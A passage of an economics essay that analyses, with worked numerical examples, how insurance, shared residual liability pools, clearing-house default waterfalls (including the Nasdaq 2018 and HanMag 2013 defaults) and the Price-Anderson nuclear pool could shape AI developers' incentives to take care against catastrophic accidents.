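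A deductible can't fix the developer's problem, though. The $0.3bn of care would be worth its cost to the developer only if the deductible exceeded $30bn, three times the developer's assets. A deductible can put at most the developer's own $10bn back at risk, and the developer was already declining the care with that much at risk.

Holmstrom proved that any signal of care, however noisy, improves the contract if it adds information beyond the outcome itself and costs nothing to collect and use. An insurer therefore doesn't need to see everything a developer does. An audit that is often wrong still has some value, as does an investigation done only after a bad outcome. The proof doesn't establish how much a signal is worth, so it can't show that a particular audit justifies its cost. The prospect of an investigation also does little to deter a firm that the accident would bankrupt anyway.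 For catastrophes, insurers would have to gather signals beforehand and reflect them in the premium.

### Five firms that share the excess

The developer could instead belong to a group of five developers, each with $10bn in assets and the same 2% chance of causing $100bn of harm. If one has an accident, it pays first, and the other four share whatever it cannot pay, up to their own assets. In 2025, Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed a similar scheme for leading AI firms, called "shared residual liability".

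An accident now wipes out all five firms, and the victims receive $50bn instead of $10bn. One developer's care still saves that developer $0.1bn, but it also saves each of the other four $0.1bn, because the accident would have cost them $10bn each. The joint gain of $0.5bn exceeds the $0.3bn cost of care, so the group wants every member to take care.

With n firms, the joint gain is n × $0.1bn. Three firms together gain $0.3bn, which equals the cost, so the group is indifferent. A fourth firm makes the precaution worthwhile. The group values care as highly as society does only once it has ten firms, with $100bn between them. The group of five would still turn down a precaution that society would want if it cost $0.7bn and halved the risk, because the group would gain only $0.5bn.

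What the group wants is not what each member will do. These are one developer's expected yearly costs, including the cost of its own care and ignoring the small chance of two accidents in the same year:

| | Other four take care | Other four don't |
|---|---|---|
| This developer takes care | $0.8bn | $1.2bn |
| This developer doesn't | $0.6bn | $1.0bn |

Each developer saves $0.2bn by skipping care, whatever the others do. If all five skip it, each bears costs of $1.0bn, compared with $0.8bn if all five take care. Sharing the excess gives the developers a collective reason to be careful but doesn't change any individual developer's incentive.

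To close the gap, the pool must make carelessness cost a member more than $0.2bn. It could add a surcharge to the contributions of members it finds careless, and Holmstrom's argument implies that its evidence need not be perfect. Suppose the pool audits every member each year, and the audit flags 80% of careless members and 20% of careful ones. Carelessness then raises the chance of a surcharge by 60 percentage points, so a surcharge above about $0.33bn is enough. Careful members would still pay it one year in five, on average.

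The pool has to collect the surcharge before an accident, because afterwards the member has nothing left to pay with. Each member's care is worth $0.2bn a year to the group after subtracting the cost of that care. If auditing a member costs more than this, it is not worthwhile for the group, though it might still be for the public.

The developers also wouldn't form this pool voluntarily. Each expects to lose $0.2bn a year outside the pool but $0.8bn inside it, even if every member takes care, because members pay for harm that victims would otherwise bear. A government would have to compel them to join or offer something valuable in exchange.

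### Sharing from the first dollar

The pool's effect on care depends heavily on when it starts paying. Suppose a smaller accident does $10bn of harm, which any of the five members could pay for alone. If the pool divides this loss equally from the first dollar, each member pays $2bn. Halving the chance of the accident from 2% to 1% then saves the responsible firm an expected $0.02bn, rather than the $0.1bn it would save if it paid the whole loss itself.

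The other four now gain $0.08bn together, so the joint gain is still $0.1bn. The pool has moved four-fifths of the stake in preventing the accident to firms that don't control the risk. It hasn't increased the total stake, because the responsible firm could have paid for everything anyway. A precaution that costs $0.05bn and halves the risk was worth taking for a firm on its own and is still worth taking for the group, but a member that considers only its own costs will skip it.

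A retention can restore the incentive. If the responsible member pays the first $3.75bn alone and the five divide the remaining $6.25bn equally, that member pays $5bn in all. Halving the risk then saves it $0.05bn, just enough to cover the precaution.

A pool that covers only losses beyond what a firm can pay does not weaken the firm's incentive to take care, but one that starts paying at a lower level of loss does, so it needs correspondingly better monitoring.

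### Free-riding when nobody knows who was careless

Sharing losses equally from the first dollar raises a version of the problem that *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analysed for groups of workers. Team members divide their total output among themselves, and can see that total but not one another's effort. Holmstrom proved that if the shares add up to exactly the output, no way of dividing it leads everyone to make the efficient effort.

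The same argument applies to losses. A firm takes the right care only if it bears the full cost of each extra dollar of harm. For all five firms to do so, their shares must add up to 500%, but the shares in a pool that collects only what it pays out add up to 100%. Border (2004), in the lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams*, calls this argument a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth sharing rules, and then gives a proof that also covers rules with sudden jumps. If nobody can tell who slacked, the rule must penalize every member enough to deter them. But the penalties can add up only to the amount by which one member's slacking reduces the total, which is too little for all five.

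A pool can make every member face the full loss from an accident by collecting more than the loss in total. After a $10bn accident, it could charge each of its five members $10bn, pay the victims $10bn and give the other $40bn to an outsider. But the outsider would then make $40bn from the accident. Rasmusen (1987) points out this danger in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, and *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (1984) offers it as one reason organisations supervise people more often than they use such schemes.

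Rasmusen also found an exception to Holmstrom's theorem. If members are risk-averse enough, or if the group can impose large enough penalties, it can balance its budget and still get efficient effort by threatening random punishment. Either one randomly chosen member pays and the others benefit (the "scapegoat" version), or everyone pays except one randomly chosen member (the "massacre" version). This seems unlikely to work for AI accidents. Output in Rasmusen's model depends only on effort, so no one is punished if everyone makes the efficient effort. But a careful AI developer still has a 1% chance of an accident each year, and members with $10bn each may not be able to pay large enough penalties.

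Holmstrom's theorem concerns teams that see only their total output. An AI pool will often know whose model caused the harm and can make that firm pay first, so the theorem is less of a problem for it. The theorem applies fully when nobody can trace the fault, for instance when agents from three developers interact and something goes wrong. It also explains why the layers that members share can't be expected to make them careful without monitoring.

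### Can members monitor one another?

In 1991, Richard Arnott and Joseph Stiglitz examined what happens when insured people also promise to help one another. If they can observe each other's care better than the insurer can, the extra help can make everyone better off. If they can't, it does harm, because they have more cover but nobody monitors their care any better.

The five developers can also illustrate the harmful case. An insurer that can't observe care leaves each developer a $10bn retention to keep it careful. If the developers then agree to split any retention equally, each one's stake in its own accident falls to $2bn, which weakens the incentive the retention was meant to create. An insurer would want to know about such an agreement and would probably forbid it.

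It is uncertain whether AI developers would monitor one another well. They know better than any insurer what careful work looks like, and in the five-firm pool each has $10bn at risk from the others' conduct. But they keep their methods secret from one another, and a member might exaggerate a rival's failings to slow that rival down.

Monitoring has a free-rider problem too. If it costs $0.15bn a year to keep one developer honest, no other member will pay for it alone, because each gains only $0.1bn from that developer's care. Together, the four other members gain $0.4bn, so they should be willing to split the cost. A pool therefore has good reason to employ its own inspectors, paid from everyone's contributions, rather than rely on members to watch each other informally.

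### Pooling when nobody knows the odds

Göran Skogh and Hong Wu argued in 2005 that a group can share risk without knowing the probability of loss, which an insurer needs to set a premium, provided its members believe their risks are alike.

In the earlier example of a $10bn accident, a firm on its own has some chance p of losing $10bn. In a pool of five that splits losses equally, it has roughly five times that chance of losing $2bn. Whatever p is, pooling leaves the firm's expected loss unchanged and makes its worst single bill much smaller. The members can therefore disagree about whether p is 2% or 0.2% and still all want to join, as long as each thinks its own p is about the same as everyone else's. They pay only after a loss, so they don't have to agree on a price.

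But a pool that doesn't estimate risk can't charge riskier members more. Suppose one of five members skips care and keeps its annual chance of a $10bn loss at 2%, while the other four are at 1%. Expected losses total $0.6bn a year, and each member pays $0.12bn. The careless member would have expected to pay $0.2bn alone, so it saves $0.08bn, and each careful member pays $0.02bn more than its own expected loss. If the careful members notice, they may leave.

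A pool could avoid this without knowing p. It only needs to know members' relative risk, so that it can charge one member twice as much as another if it is about twice as risky. Inspectors can often rank firms by how careful they are, even if they don't know how often disasters will happen. Risk-rated contributions are therefore more practical for AI than the lack of loss data might suggest, though a pool that ranks its members badly will still reward the wrong ones.

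The argument for pooling that doesn't rely on probabilities applies only to losses that members would otherwise have paid. For the part of a $100bn accident that no single firm can pay, joining the pool makes members worse off at any probability p.

### When insurers make firms more careful

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tried to set out when insurance makes firms more careful overall, because the models' results are opposite under different conditions. Trout, who was also lead author on the AI insurance plan discussed earlier, did this research before joining the insurance business.

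Trout starts from an ideal case in which firms are rational and well informed, can pay for all the harm they do, and face courts that work properly. They already take the right amount of care, so insurance can only make things worse. Insurers can help only where something has already pushed care below the right level. Trout lists many such distortions:

- Firms can't pay for all the harm they may cause.
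- Competition punishes firms that spend on safety, especially if the spending comes long before any return.
- Rivals can copy safety research, so each firm does too little of it.
- An accident at one firm damages the whole industry's reputation, and each firm counts only its own share.
- Firms expect a government bailout.
- Managers are overconfident, or judged on short-term profits.

These determine how much good insurance could do, but how much it actually does depends on the customer, the kind of risk, the insurer and the structure of the insurance market. Trout expects the biggest benefit for rare catastrophes that hurt people who aren't the firm's customers. Customers may stop buying a product that injures them, which gives the firm some reason to make it safe whatever the insurer does, but bystanders have no such influence.

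In the one-firm example, an uninsured developer would take any precaution that halves the danger for less than $0.1bn, but with full insurance it may stop. Insurance can also lead the developer to take such precautions when they cost between $0.1bn and $1bn, which it would otherwise refuse to do. Insurance makes the developer safer if the insurer can check that it takes enough of the expensive precautions and the developer doesn't drop too many of the cheap ones.

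Shared research could bring even larger gains. Suppose a research project would halve the accident risk at all five developers. One uninsured developer would gain $0.1bn a year from it, while an insurer that fully covered all five would save $5bn a year in claims and wouldn't mind that they all used the results. Trout gives the real example of car insurance, where a few large insurers jointly funded a research institute that improves safety technology and rates vehicles' crashworthiness.

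This is why Trout favours a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, for the leading AI developers. It would cover catastrophes and leave routine losses to ordinary insurers. Competing insurers may cut prices to win customers and ask fewer questions, and each keeps only part of the benefit of safety research. Trout thinks such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless the law requires developers to buy the cover and stops them from relying on their own captive insurers.

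Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that crude pricing would still do some good. Premiums based only on a company's size and how widely it deploys its models wouldn't reward care, but they would rise with activity, as the $2bn flat premium does in the example. Trout favors insuring catastrophes because it gives an insurer a large enough financial stake to investigate and demand safeguards, not because it spreads the risk, which pooling does poorly for losses of this kind.

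Trout concedes that insurers have sometimes protected their customers from liability without making anyone safer. After some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, in case those findings became evidence of negligence. Trout proposes stricter disclosure rules and no-fault liability for catastrophes, so that firms no longer save money by hiding carelessness. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout answers, doubt that liability insurers will price AI safety risks in a way that encourages firms to reduce them.

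Trout's conditions are useful for judging a proposed scheme, but they don't predict the size of the benefit, and Trout does not try to estimate it. The argument for a single insurer also has an obvious weakness, because a monopolist that covered five developers would have only five customers, and in a mutual those customers would own it. Trout replies that no single member would control the board. That guards against favouritism toward one firm, but not against all five preferring lower standards.

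### What these models leave out

The five-firm example assumes that accidents happen independently. If the developers train their models in similar ways, one flaw may bankrupt all five at once, and one firm's care then saves the others nothing. If half of all accidents are of this kind, the four other firms' gain from one developer's care falls from $0.4bn to $0.2bn. The joint gain is then $0.3bn, which only covers the cost of care. If more than half are of this kind, the group would prefer that its members didn't pay for care. Members who share a flaw are also likely to have missed it for the same reason, which makes them worse at monitoring each other for the most dangerous failures.

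The example also assumes that victims can always prove their case. If they succeed only half the time, every stake halves. The joint gain for five firms drops to $0.25bn, and they choose not to take the care. Better monitoring inside the pool wouldn't help, because the members no longer want the care that monitoring would enforce.

Racing between developers adds a cost that most of the models omit. Suppose longer testing costs a developer $0.3bn and delays a release, which loses it another $0.5bn in business, so that its total cost of care is $0.8bn. If the customers go to another member of the pool, the group loses nothing from the delay and should still insist on the testing. If they go to a developer outside the pool, perhaps in another country, the group bears the full $0.8bn, which exceeds its $0.5bn gain from the testing. A pool would therefore do more to slow a race if it included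 every serious competitor, but it would also start to look like a cartel, since its members would be agreeing on when to release their products.

Full insurance with a premium that depends on the developer's care works slightly better, because taking care saves the developer $1bn. But if being first is worth several billion dollars, no fair premium in this example would make the developer wait.

Money is a weak deterrent for the largest harms. If an accident would do $10 trillion of damage, and care can cut its annual chance from 0.02% to 0.01%, the expected benefit to society is $1bn a year, as before. The developer still has only $10bn to lose, so it saves an expected $1m a year, and all five firms together save $5m. An insurer with $50bn of capital would also go bankrupt long before it had paid the claims, so it has little reason to charge for the losses it will never pay. Shavell's models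 avoid this problem by assuming that insurers can always pay. If the accident killed a large part of the population, there might be no working court to order payment.

Insurance also does little about deliberate harm. Trout limits the argument to accidents because people can't buy cover for harm they intend to cause.

Shavell's 1986 paper discusses two remedies that don't depend on how much money a firm has. Criminal penalties, including prison, can deter managers who have nothing more to lose financially, but they are costly to impose. Safety regulation can require precautions before the activity starts, but the regulator has to know which precautions to demand. If insurers can't observe a developer's care, regulators may find it just as hard to observe. A firm that obeys the rules still doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may run too many risky models.

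## Clearing houses and their default funds

A clearing house protects traders from one another's failure. Suppose a power producer agrees to sell a retailer electricity next year at €40 per megawatt-hour. If the market price rises to €45, the contract saves the retailer €5 per megawatt-hour, provided the producer honours it. A clearing house replaces this contract with two. It buys from the producer and sells to the retailer on the same terms, so each deals only with the clearing house.

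The clearing house's purchases and sales match, so price changes cost it nothing as long as everyone pays. It loses money when a *member*, a firm that trades through it, cannot pay. It must still pay the members on the other side and get rid of the failed member's contracts before prices move further against it. Clearing houses call their waterfall for such losses the *default waterfall*.

### Who pays, in order

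At least once a day, members whose contracts have lost value pay the amount lost to the clearing house, which passes it on to the members whose contracts have gained. These payments are called *variation margin*. Members also provide *initial margin*, which is collateral against losses the clearing house could suffer between a member's last payment and the disposal of its contracts.

The table shows a hypothetical clearing house that allocates losses in the typical order given in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Skin in the Game* (2015). The failed member had posted $600m of initial margin. The default fund holds $1.3bn, and the clearing house has put up $40m of its own capital. These last two amounts are close to the averages for the world's main clearing houses in Huang and Takáts's *Model Risk at Central Counterparties*.

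| Source of money | $900m loss | $2.5bn loss |
|---|---|---|
| Failed member's initial margin | $600m | $600m |
| Failed member's share of the default fund | $60m | $60m |
| Clearing house's own capital | $40m | $40m |
| Surviving members' shares of the fund | $200m | $1,240m |
| Further calls on surviving members (up to $400m) | 0 | $400m |
| Cuts to winning members' gains | 0 | $160m |

Initial margin does most of the work. Huang and Takáts put it at around 90% of the money that clearing houses hold in advance. International standards require it to cover at least 99% of the estimated range of losses, and a clearing house can't use one member's margin to pay for another member's failure. It was enough even for the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt in 2008. Its interest rate swaps at a London clearing house had a face value of $9 trillion, and unwinding them used up about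 a third of the margin held, according to BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018). (The BIS, or Bank for International Settlements, is an institution owned by central banks. CCP stands for "central counterparty", the formal name for this kind of clearing house.)

The clearing house raises the last two layers only when it needs them. The first is a further call on members, which works like a retrospective premium. If that isn't enough, the second lets the clearing house pay winning members less than they are owed. Suppose losing members owe $1bn on a particular day and winning members are due $1bn. If $160m is missing, the clearing house collects $840m and pays each winner 84 cents on the dollar. Because total gains always equal total losses, the missing amount can never exceed the gains available to cut.

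### Why the order matters

The Reserve Bank of Australia's general principle is that whoever is best placed to control a risk should have the strongest incentive to do so. A defaulting member chose its own trades, so its money covers losses first. The clearing house decides whom to admit and how much margin to collect, so its capital is used next. Surviving members' money is used after both, because they didn't choose the failed trades or, for the most part, the safety rules.

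If the surviving members paid before the clearing house, the clearing house could attract business by asking for little margin and leave its members to bear the losses. This temptation may be real, since BIS notes that some observers suggest competition influences margin levels.

In the EU, *Regulation (EU) No 648/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as EMIR, requires the first four layers in this order. Elsewhere the order varies. In 2015 the Options Clearing Corporation in the United States had none of its own capital in the waterfall, and the Australian clearing house ASX Clear collected no default-fund contributions from members.

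Margin also gives members a stronger incentive to limit their risk than the default fund does. Suppose ten equal members each post $100m of margin and share a $200m fund in proportion to their margin, so each contributes $20m. One member then doubles its positions. It must post another $100m of margin, all from its own money. The fund must also double to $400m, because it has to cover a default by the largest member. The growing member now posts $200m of the $1,100m total margin, so its contribution to the fund rises by $53m to $73m. The other nine pay the remaining $147m of the increase, even though their risks haven't changed.

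The fund is much cheaper than margin, however. An extra $200m of protection against the failure of any one of the ten members takes $200m if they share it, but $2bn if each must post $200m as margin. Clearing houses therefore use margin for losses that are fairly likely and the fund for rare ones.

The economists Bruno Biais, Florian Heider and Marie Hoerova examined the effect on incentives in two papers, which Huang and Takáts summarize. In 2012 they warned that clearing creates moral hazard if it fully insures traders against a counterparty's failure, since traders then have little reason to care whom they trade with. In 2016 they found that margin can prevent moral hazard. In that model, a firm that is losing heavily on a contract has less reason to manage its other risks well, because much of the benefit would go to the party it owes. A margin call moves some of the firm's assets out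 of its control, so it can't lose them through carelessness. But margin works only if the bad news arrives while the firm still has assets to hand over.

### How large the layers must be

International standards require a clearing house to hold enough money in advance to survive the failure of its largest member in "extreme but plausible" market conditions (*cover one*). If it is important to several countries' financial systems, or clears especially complex products, it must hold enough to survive the failure of any two members (*cover two*).

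Suppose a stress test finds that the three largest members could cause losses of $700m, $500m and $300m beyond their margin. A cover-one standard then requires $700m and a cover-two standard requires $1.2bn. EU law combines the two approaches. The default fund alone must cover the largest member's loss or the combined losses of the second and third, whichever is greater. Here that is $800m. The fund and the clearing house's other resources must together cover the two largest losses, which total $1.2bn. A third failure in the same crisis could exhaust this money and force the clearing house to call on members for more.

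These rules set the total but not how much the clearing house itself must contribute. EU law requires it to contribute at least 25% of its minimum regulatory capital. That capital covers things such as operating risks and the cost of winding the business down, so the required contribution doesn't necessarily grow when members take larger positions. Singapore's rule can require far more capital. It set the contribution at 25% of the default fund, according to ISDA's *Review of clearing house risk management procedures* (2014), a letter from the trade association for derivatives dealers and users.

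### Auctions that penalize weak bids

A clearing house often auctions a failed member's contracts to other members. The lower the winning bid, the larger the loss the waterfall has to cover. Members want this loss to be small because their fund contributions are at stake, but each also wants to buy the contracts cheaply.

Some clearing houses discourage careless bids in the auction of a failed member's positions by using the fund contributions of the least competitive bidders first. Suppose ten surviving members have $20m each in the fund, and $60m of the loss remains after the failed member and the clearing house have paid. If the ten share it equally, each loses $6m however it bid. If the three weakest bidders pay first, each loses $20m and the other seven lose nothing. A careless bid could therefore cost a member an extra $14m.

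This gives members a reason to help limit the damage after a failure. It doesn't make the failed member more careful beforehand, and it works only if there are enough bidders to tell whose bid was weak.

### Nasdaq Clearing, 2018

Clearing houses rarely fail. BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) lists three cases in the preceding 50 years, in Paris, Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong. Nasdaq Clearing, a Swedish clearing house, survived a crisis in September 2018, but one trader's losses used up most of a fund that belonged to other members.

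The trader, Einar Aas, had bet that German and Nordic electricity prices would move closer together. On September 10 the gap between them widened by €5.56. The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and Nasdaq's margin model for the gap covered changes of up to about €4, according to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018). Aas couldn't pay the resulting margin call in full, and Nasdaq declared a default at 8:20 the next morning.

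Nasdaq invited four other members to a closed auction, and the winning bid left a loss of €114m beyond Aas's collateral. Nasdaq covered the first €7m from its own capital, and the other members' contributions to the commodities default fund covered the remaining €107m. BIS puts that fund at €166m. Nasdaq told each member to replace about 68.2% of its contribution, and all had done so by September 17.

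Aas's positions accounted for less than 5% of the initial margin in Nasdaq's commodities business, but initial margin was a flawed measure of the danger he posed. Nasdaq had based his margin on price movements over the previous year, then given him a 50% discount on the assumption that German and Nordic prices would continue to move together. It charged him nothing extra for holding a large part of a shrinking market, where selling quickly would be expensive.

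The auction may have increased the loss. *Spotlight on auction in €114m Nasdaq clearing blow-up*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, points out that the price move was only 39% larger than the margin model covered. The move alone would explain a loss of €114m beyond the margin only if Aas had posted about €290m of margin against that bet. BIS found no public record of how much collateral he provided. If he provided much less, low bids probably account for some of the loss.

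Nasdaq's rules also did little to discourage low bids, because all surviving members shared losses in proportion to their contributions. If a bidder with 5% of the fund could lower its bid by €10m and still win, it would gain €10m on the contracts and lose only €0.5m through the fund. Using the lowest bidders' contributions first would have made a low bid riskier, though it might not have helped much with only four bidders.

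Aas's default also exposed weaknesses in how Nasdaq supervised its members. Finansinspektionen's *Warning and administrative fine* (2021), a decision by the Swedish financial regulator, found that Nasdaq required the same minimum capital from every member in a category, however large its positions. Nasdaq checked members' finances against this minimum only once a year, using their annual reports. Aas was the only member who was a private individual.

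The regulator fined Nasdaq SEK 300m for these and other breaches, including errors in calculating margin, though it later said it had not established that those errors caused the 2018 losses. Finansinspektionen's *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine* records that an appeal court reduced the fine to SEK 250m, which became final in 2023. Even the reduced fine was more than three times the SEK 70m (about €7m) of its own capital that Nasdaq had lost as its layer of the waterfall.

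The members eventually recovered much of their original €107m. Nasdaq paid them about €20m, and most of the rest of what they recovered presumably came from Aas. Nasdaq put their final losses at SEK 250m to SEK 350m, or roughly €24m to €33m. Nasdaq's own capital had been first in line to absorb the loss, and Nasdaq had promised that any money it recovered would repay the members in full before it restored that capital.

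Nasdaq put another SEK 200m of its own capital ahead of the members' money for 90 days, almost three times as much as it had put at risk before the default.

### HanMag Securities, 2013

Five years earlier, the Korea Exchange had used its members' money before its own to cover a broker's losses. HanMag Securities was a small Korean broker with a market value of about $20m. On December 12, 2013, someone setting up its automated trading software entered "remaining days/0" instead of "remaining days/365" in an interest rate formula. The software then offered to trade options at absurd prices. It offered to sell one option for 0.51 points when it could have sold it for 32.5, according to Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*.

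HanMag lost 46.2bn won, or about $45m, in 143 seconds. It asked the exchange to delay settlement, but the exchange refused and paid the firms on the other side of the trades the next day. HanMag's own money covered little of the loss. The exchange required brokers to post margin in advance for their customers' trades, as Finadium's *The Korea Exchange* explains, but gave them until the next day for trades on their own account, and by then HanMag was insolvent.

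The surviving members' shares of a 200bn won fund were next to be used, and the exchange's capital could be used only after the whole fund had run out. *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error* reports that all the members lost part of their contributions and the exchange paid nothing. The loss would have had to be more than four times as large before the exchange paid anything. Yet the exchange had set the rule that allowed HanMag to trade first and post margin later, and it had no system for cancelling a flood of mistaken orders.

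A single case can't establish that the exchange was careless because it had nothing at stake. HanMag's bankruptcy trustee accused the exchange of negligent supervision, but the courts rejected the claim. The exchange had also already committed its own capital to absorb losses before its members' capital in its separate clearing service for privately negotiated derivatives, as ISDA noted when it urged the exchange to do the same for listed derivatives.

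The Korean financial regulator sought to change the law so that clearing houses' own money would be used before surviving members' contributions. The Korea Exchange now lists a layer of its own reserve directly after the failed member's assets. It also introduced a "kill switch" that lets brokers cancel all their pending orders at once.

The exchange sued HanMag's estate for 41.1bn won, and the Supreme Court ruled for the exchange in April 2023, more than nine years after the accident. It recovered only 3.4bn won, or about 8%, according to BizHankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds*. Most of the firms that had profited from the error gave the money back, but the courts let one hedge fund keep a profit of about 36bn won.

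### Does own capital make clearing houses more careful?

Huang and Takáts tested this idea in a study that the BIS first published in 2020. They collected public disclosures covering mid-2015 to the end of 2018 from 39 clearing-house groups, which together ran 120 services.

Outsiders can't directly observe how carefully a clearing house sets margin, so Huang and Takáts looked at *margin breaches*, cases in which a position lost more than its initial margin would have covered. They used five measures:

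- the number of breaches
- the share of trades without a breach
- the difference between that share and the clearing house's own target
- the average size of a breach
- the size of the largest breach

The study compared each service with itself over time and adjusted for changes that affected all services in the same period. On all five measures, a service had a better record when it had more of its own capital at risk. The evidence is fairly weak, however. The result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level on only two measures, and at the looser 10% level on the other three. The model explained only about 1% or less of the variation in four measures and less than 10% in the fifth.

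Huang and Takáts also looked at the capital that clearing houses hold for other purposes and don't lose when a member fails. If clearing houses with more money were simply better run, those with more of this capital should also have fewer breaches. But the results were mixed. Services with more of it did worse on two measures, better on one, and not clearly different on the other two. This gives some support to the idea that the money has to be at risk to matter.

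The study shows a correlation but doesn't establish a cause. Huang and Takáts point out that a clearing house that trusts its margin model may put up more capital to demonstrate its confidence, so good models may lead to more capital rather than the reverse. A new risk manager or pressure from a regulator could also improve the model and increase the capital at the same time. A stronger test would need a rule that forced some clearing houses to put up more capital for reasons unrelated to the quality of their models.

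The measures also mostly capture ordinary errors. The average breach was less than $5m, whereas Aas's default cost €114m. The study concerns the organisation that sets the safety rules, not the members that take the risks. It therefore supports giving the manager of an AI pool a stake in how well it inspects developers, but is much weaker evidence about how the developers themselves would behave.

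### How much own capital is enough?

Large members want clearing houses to risk more of their own money. At an industry conference in 2016, a JP Morgan representative suggested 10% of the default fund, which Clarus' *CCP Skin in the Game* called "an oddly spurious number". The table applies that percentage to the amounts the Reserve Bank of Australia listed in 2015. Some services have changed since, but the table shows how far apart the two sides were.

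| Service | Own capital | Members' contributions | Own capital as share of total | 10% of members' contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CME, base service | $100m | $3,338m | 2.9% | $334m |
| CME, interest rate swaps | $150m | $2,473m | 5.7% | $247m |
| Eurex Clearing | €50m | €3,340m | 1.5% | €334m |
| ICE Clear Credit | $50m | $1,834m | 2.7% | $183m |
| LCH SwapClear | £30m | £2,726m | 1.1% | £273m |
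| ASX Clear (Futures) | A$450m | A$200m | 69% | A$20m |

LCH would have needed about nine times as much capital. ASX Clear (Futures) used a very different arrangement, putting A$120m of its own money ahead of any surviving member's and adding two more layers of its own later in the waterfall.

The disagreement is partly about who pays. Murphy's *I've got you under my skin* models the waterfall and finds that, under reasonable assumptions, clearing houses want their own layer as small as possible, while members prefer a larger one. Neither side's preference is a reliable guide to what would make the system safest.

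Clearing houses have some good arguments against putting much more of their own capital into the waterfall. If their layer became very large, members would be less likely to lose money and might pay less attention to how the clearing house is run. A clearing house could also struggle to replace a large amount of capital after a crisis, whereas many members could each replace a small amount more easily. Higher capital could also lead it to charge more margin, which might discourage companies from using derivatives to protect themselves against price changes.

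The Reserve Bank of Australia proposes judging the size of the layer against the clearing house's own capital rather than the default fund. This makes sense if the layer is meant to encourage the clearing house to be careful. A loss of $50m matters to a company with $200m of capital, whether the default fund holds $1bn or $10bn. The size of the fund matters more if the layer is meant to protect surviving members from losses.

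But even this test depends on whose capital is counted. Nasdaq's figures imply a minimum capital requirement of about SEK 516m for the clearing house, so the SEK 70m it lost was a substantial 14% of that. The same loss, about €7m, was very small for the parent group, which had a turnover of more than $4bn in 2019. The same problem could arise if an AI developer or pool manager held its retention in a small subsidiary.

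The EU has since required clearing houses to provide a second layer of their own capital. They must use it before other recovery measures, such as further calls on members, according to the *Final Report* of ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator. The size of each clearing house's layer depends partly on features that regulators consider risky. EACH, the European clearing houses' association, objected that the proposed formula penalized its members for legal and supervised practices such as clearing in more than one currency. An AI fund that charged risk-rated contributions would probably face similar complaints.

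### How AI losses differ

A clearing house measures its members' losses every day, so a member that is getting into trouble usually has to pay while it still has money, and a missed payment is an immediate warning. AI developers have no equivalent. A dangerous flaw could remain in a widely used model for months without changing any price, and the first sign of it might be an accident.

Collateral would also be difficult to arrange. Clearing houses can estimate how much margin they need from long records of price changes, and Nasdaq's estimate was still wrong. Nobody has comparable data on serious AI accidents. Even with an accurate estimate, a developer with $10bn couldn't post enough collateral for a $100bn accident. Without margin, an AI pool would lack the layer that supplies about 90% of a clearing house's prepared funds and gives each member the most direct reason to limit its risks.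 Members would have to share losses that a clearing house normally charges to the member responsible.

A clearing house can stop a loss from growing by auctioning the failed member's contracts, often within days or weeks. An AI pool would have no such contracts to auction after an injury or damage to a power grid. It could demand that the developer withdraw the model, but claims for harm already done might take years to settle, and the pool would have to start paying before anyone knew the final cost.

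In the last layer of its waterfall, a clearing house can always balance its books by cutting traders' gains, because when one trader loses money on a contract, another gains the same amount. This layer has no counterpart for AI accidents, which can destroy wealth without enriching anyone. The people harmed may also have no connection with the AI industry, whereas members of a clearing house agreed in advance to rules under which they might not be paid in full.

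## Nuclear liability pools

About 97% of the money available to victims of a serious US nuclear accident would come from payments that plant operators have promised to make afterwards, whereas clearing houses collect most of their money before a member fails. Congress created the nuclear arrangement in the *Price-Anderson Act* of 1957 to give victims a reliable source of compensation and to let private companies build reactors without fearing unlimited lawsuits.

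### Who pays, in order

The first layer is private liability insurance of $500m for each plant site, the most the market offers. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, writes all of these policies. If an accident does more than $500m of damage to the public, every operator in the country owes a retrospective premium on each of its large reactors. Each premium is an equal share of the excess, up to about $158m, according to *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. A surcharge of up to 5% applies if the money runs short. The scheme includes 95 reactors, one of which has closed.

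| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | One site | $0.50bn |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158.0m | $15.01bn |
| Surcharge | 95 × $7.9m | $0.75bn |
| Total | | $16.26bn |

Some papers on AI liability put the second layer at about $13bn. That figure dates from 2020, when operators could owe up to $137.6m for each of 94 reactors.

The operators' liability is capped at about $16.3bn in total. Congress has committed itself to considering further relief, but the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. This commitment is weaker than a backstop because nobody has promised to pay a particular amount.

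The second layer would also pay slowly. An operator has to pay at most $24.7m per reactor per year, so collecting the full $165.9m would take almost seven years. Some operators might not pay at all, since many reactors belong to subsidiaries that own little else. ANI would cover up to $30m in defaults after a single accident, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress that consultants prepared for the NRC. That is less than a fifth of what an operator could now owe for one reactor. At a U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 107-666*), a participant asked how Congress could be sure that companies would have the money.

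The government originally provided most of the cover. In 1957 insurers offered $60m, four times the most they had made available to any other US industry, and the government promised another $500m. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with retrospective premiums, at first $5m per reactor. The government's share reached zero in November 1982, 25 years after the original promise, when the 80th large reactor received its licence. Operators were then liable for up to 80 × $5m = $400m, and insurance of $160m made up the rest of the original $560m.

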